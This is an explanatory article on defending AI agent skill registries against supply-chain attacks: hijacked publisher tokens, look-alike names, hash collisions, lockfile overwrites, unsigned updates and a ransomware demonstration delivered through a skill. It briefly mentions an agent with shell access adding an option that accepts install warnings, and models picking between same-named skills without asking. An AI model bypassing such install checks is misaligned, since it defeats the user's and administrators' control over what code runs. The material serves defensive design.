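An attacker can also take over a publisher's account. *skills registry threat models* describes a common weakness in which one access token can publish everything a user owns, never expires and sits unencrypted in the home folder, where any program running as that user can read it. A malicious skill on a developer's machine could steal the token and publish harmful versions of the developer's skills under their correct names.

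Names also change hands for legitimate reasons. ClawHub lets owners rename skills, merge them or transfer them to another publisher, and it redirects the old slug after a rename or merge. When an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves the slug for 30 days. *skills registry threat models* notes that updates follow these changes, so a user can end up with a skill that has a different owner, comes from a different source repository and needs more access. It also warns that a fixed holding period lets attackers predict when a name will become available. Permanently retiring the full name, including the publisher, would prevent attackers from claiming it while leaving the short name available to other publishers.

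### Verified publishers

A registry can check that an account belongs to the organisation it names, for example by asking the publisher to prove that it controls example-org's web domain. This stops a stranger from posing as example-org, provided users can see the result and publishers can't imitate it. OpenClaw reserves topic labels such as `official` and `verified` on ClawHub, so publishers can't add them to their own listings. They can still write "official" in a skill's description, which is the text the model reads.

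Verification establishes who owns an account, but not whether each release is safe. OpenClaw checks community releases before downloading them and refuses any that ClawHub has marked as malicious, but it skips this check for official publishers. Skipping it saves time while the publisher controls the account. If an attacker took over the account, this check would not protect users from malicious releases.

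### Content hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Even a small change to the data produces a very different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of `hello` begins with `2cf24dba` and that of `Hello` with `185f8db3`. There is no publicly known practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

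Let S₀ be the first copy of a skill that a user installs, and H the hash function. The install program records

h = H(S₀)

and later accepts a copy S only if H(S) = h. This detects the altered clones described earlier, as long as the user installed the clone before the attacker changed it. But if S₀ was already an attacker's skill, h is the correct hash of the wrong files, and those files will pass every later check. To test the first copy, the user needs a hash that example-org published somewhere the attacker can't change.

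For a skill, the program has to hash a whole folder. Mintlify's *lock files* documents that, before the November changes, Vercel's program sorted the files by path and passed each path and then the file's contents to SHA-256, so renaming a file also changed the hash. The published code doesn't mark where a path ends and the contents begin. A file `ab` containing `c` and a file `a` containing `bc` therefore both produce the input `abc` and have the same hash. Including the length of each part in the input would fix this. Vercel has since changed the hash, but the release notes don't explain the new calculation.

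A draft format for publishing skills on websites, led by the internet company Cloudflare, also uses hashes. A site lists its skills in a file at `/.well-known/agent-skills/index.json`, with a SHA-256 digest for each one. According to specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery*, a compliant client refuses a skill whose digest doesn't match. This check would catch a file altered on a separate download server, but an attacker who controlled the website could change both the skill and the digest.

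The client must also stop when a check fails. Vercel's November release notes include a fix that prevents the program from falling back after a digest mismatch, which suggests that earlier versions could then try to fetch the skill another way.

A folder's hash doesn't cover anything the skill fetches later, including software packages it installs. AIR's test skill could have kept the same hash throughout, because AIR changed a web page and not the skill. LatticeFlow, a company that turns security guidance into checklists, recommends fixing the hash of every package a skill depends on, including the packages those packages need.

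Organisations can compare hashes across machines. The security company StepSecurity has an inventory that shows how many versions of a skill's SKILL.md are on a company's computers. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* warns that different hashes show only that the copies differ, not which one is correct. If the same malicious copy is on every machine, the inventory shows a single hash and no discrepancy.

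### Lockfiles and updates

A lockfile stores the source and hash of each installed skill so that a program can fetch the same files again. In the format that Mintlify describes, an entry for example-org's skill would look like this:

```
"code-review": {
  "source": "example-org/agent-skills",
  "sourceType": "github",
  "computedHash": "e8a9f1c2d3b4..."
}
```

The file keys each entry by the skill's short name, so it can't hold records for two skills named `code-review`. If the program installs other-dev's version, the new entry overwrites the record of where the first one came from. Using `example-org/agent-skills/code-review` as the key would avoid this.

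Vercel strengthened its lockfile in November 2026. Version 1.7.5 began to list skills missing from the disk or the lockfile. It also added a `--frozen-lockfile` option to two experimental commands. An option with that name usually makes a program fail instead of changing the lockfile. Version 1.8.0 introduced a verifiable hash, and version 1.9.0 tied each entry to the installed commit. A team that shares the lockfile can now expect the same files on each machine. However, the lockfile in an unfamiliar repository is not evidence of safety, because the repository's owner wrote it.

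An update is meant to change the files, so the old hash can't show whether the new ones are safe. *skills registry threat models* gives the example of a minor update that starts asking for a secret key to the user's Amazon cloud account. Most clients apply such a change without asking the user again, because the earlier approval was for the name.

Users can avoid surprise updates by pinning a skill, which means keeping it at a chosen version. GitHub lets users pin to a release or a commit, and its update command skips pinned skills. Publishers can also make releases immutable, so even someone who takes over the repository can't alter an old release. That person can still publish a malicious new release, which users will get if they move their pin to it. Pinning also delays security fixes.

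GitHub's program writes the source repository, version and hash into the header of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill when somebody copies it. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traced 2,193,119 cases in which a repository adopted a skill, and found that copied skills normally carry no version or record of origin. GitHub's method would supply this information, but anyone who edits the file can also edit the record. Adding the record also changes the file, so the stored hash matches the source folder, not the copy on the user's disk.

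### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. From the private key k and the skill S, the publisher computes

σ = Sign(k, H(S)),

and the client uses the public key to check that σ matches the files. If an attacker alters the skill on a mirror or in the registry's storage, the check fails. Unlike a recorded hash, a signature also works for a new version, because the publisher can sign each release with the same key.

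The signature check proves that somebody with example-org's key signed these files, but not that the signer is honest or still controls the key. The client also needs to know which public key belongs to example-org. An attacker can correctly sign a malicious skill with their own key, and a message that reads only "valid signature" would still be true, so the message has to name the signer.

ClawHub has part of such a system for plugins. With trusted publishing, a plugin's managers name a GitHub repository and an automated workflow that may publish it. GitHub then vouches for each run, so the publisher doesn't need to store a long-lived token, as OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains. An attacker then has no such token to steal, but somebody who controls the repository may be able to run the workflow. In November 2026 the method still wasn't available for skills. *skills registry threat models*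 criticises this kind of gap, in which a registry adds protection for packages that obviously run code but not for instructions that an agent will follow.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks and their main countermeasures in *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5*. It recommends signing and registry scans against malicious skills, and fixed versions with hash checks against unwanted changes in updates. For supply chain attacks, it recommends records of origin and transparency logs, which are public lists of releases that nobody can secretly rewrite. A log wouldn't block a release made with a stolen key, but the real publisher could see it there and report it. OWASP's list had reached version 1.0 by August 2026, according to the security company Mend.

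OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a header with a required content hash, and a signature for skills in production use. The standard skill format requires neither. A hash inside the file can't cover the line that contains it, so every client would have to leave out the same text when calculating the hash. Without a signature, an attacker who changes the skill can also replace the hash.

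### Approved lists

An organisation can keep a list of reviewed skills and allow only those. This stops misspellings, homographs and invented names because none of them is on the list. It works only if each entry includes the skill's publisher and hash, but OpenClaw's per-agent list and Claude Code's permission rules store only names.

OpenClaw also lets administrators set an install policy that allows a skill, blocks it, or shows a warning. After a warning, the user must type the skill's name to continue, and OpenClaw then checks the files again. An unattended command stops at the warning unless it includes an option that accepts the warning. An agent with shell access might add that option itself, but the option can't override a block, so administrators should block skills that nobody has approved.

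Popularity is a poor guide to which repositories to review first. *Skill Constellations* found that a few repositories were the source of almost all copied skills, and that GitHub stars didn't identify them. Reviewing the 100 repositories that the study ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars. Even with the study's ranking, most of those adoptions would still have happened. A company with a list of 50 approved skills has an easier task than a registry because it can review all 50 and exclude everything else.

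### One install from start to finish

No current client combines all these protections, but most of the parts exist. Suppose a user already has `pdf-processing` from other-dev and wants example-org's skill. Under a strict design, the installation would go as follows.

To install a skill, the user types its full name, `@example-org/pdf-processing`. The program rejects the bare name `pdf-processing`, even if only one publisher uses it, because another could start using it later. The registry looks up the publisher's permanent account number, which stays the same if the publisher changes its name, and returns version 1.4.0 with its hash and signature. The program checks both before writing anything to the skills folder.

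It then finds the existing skill and shows where each one comes from:

```
Another skill named pdf-processing is already installed.

Installed   @other-dev/pdf-processing     version 0.9.2
New         @example-org/pdf-processing   version 1.4.0
            Publisher verified through example.org

[Keep both]   [Replace the installed skill]   [Cancel]
```

The program takes this information from the registry, not from the skill's header, where an attacker can write anything. OpenClaw's `verify` command already does this, showing a verified source address only if ClawHub established the source itself. If no one is present to answer, the program cancels the installation.

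The user keeps both. The program puts the new skill in `example-org/pdf-processing/`, so the folder's name still matches the name in SKILL.md. The short command `/pdf-processing` continues to run other-dev's skill until the user reassigns it. The program records the new skill outside any project, where a cloned repository can't change the record:

```
"@example-org/pdf-processing": {
  "publisherId": 48213,
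  "version": "1.4.0",
  "signedBy": "example-org",
  "sha256": "7c1e...90ab"
}
```

When the model later picks the skill, the client recalculates the hash. If the files have changed, the client doesn't load them. Otherwise, it shows "`pdf-processing` from example-org, version 1.4.0" and gives the model the instructions. The catalog entry also includes the publisher, so the model can match a user's request for example-org's skill to the right entry. Any standing permission applies to this publisher and version, not to every skill named `pdf-processing`.

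Three months later, example-org publishes version 1.5.0, signed with the same key. The program compares it with the old version and asks for approval if the skill requests new tools or secrets, or contains new scripts. Then example-org transfers the skill to a company, Example Labs. The publisher's account number changes, so the program keeps version 1.5.0 and shows the old and new owners before it accepts another update. In most current clients, by contrast, a single approval stays in effect. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran real ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

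The design leaves several decisions to people:

| Decision | What the program can show | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right publisher? | The account, its age and its verified domain | Whether the user meant example-org or `examp1e-org` |
| Is the first version safe? | The files, scan results and signature | Whether the signer is honest |
| Which skill gets the short name? | Both sources | Which one the user expects the command to run |
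| Is a change of owner legitimate? | The old and new accounts | Whether the old owner sold the skill, gave it away or lost the account |

For the first decision, the user could start from example-org's own website instead of a search result. An organisation could have one person make all four decisions and put the result on an approved list, so other employees wouldn't have to.

### Whether people read the warnings

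*skills registry threat models* asserts that people click through the trust dialog by reflex when it appears each time they open a project. This is plausible but isn't backed by measurements. No published study appears to have tested how often people read a warning about a skill's name or source, or whether the warning changes what they install. GitHub advises users to inspect a skill before installing it and provides a preview command, but it hasn't published figures on how many do.

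In many installations, the user may never see a warning about a skill's source, because an agent can skip the installer's prompts and some models choose between skills with identical names without asking. The client should therefore show the warning itself rather than rely on the model to pass it on.

The number of warnings probably matters too. If the client prompted the user about every change, someone with 20 skills that each change once a week would see 1,040 prompts a year. Publisher changes should be much rarer, and prompting only for those and for new permissions would give users less reason to approve everything automatically.

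Researchers could test this with harmless skills by asking developers to install a named skill for a real task and secretly offering some of them the same skill from a look-alike publisher. One group would see a general warning, another would see both publishers' names, and a third would have to type the publisher's name to continue. The researchers would count how many people in each group installed the wrong skill and how many gave up on the right one. They would need to repeat the test after participants had seen dozens of routine prompts, since a warning that works at first may stop working after a month.
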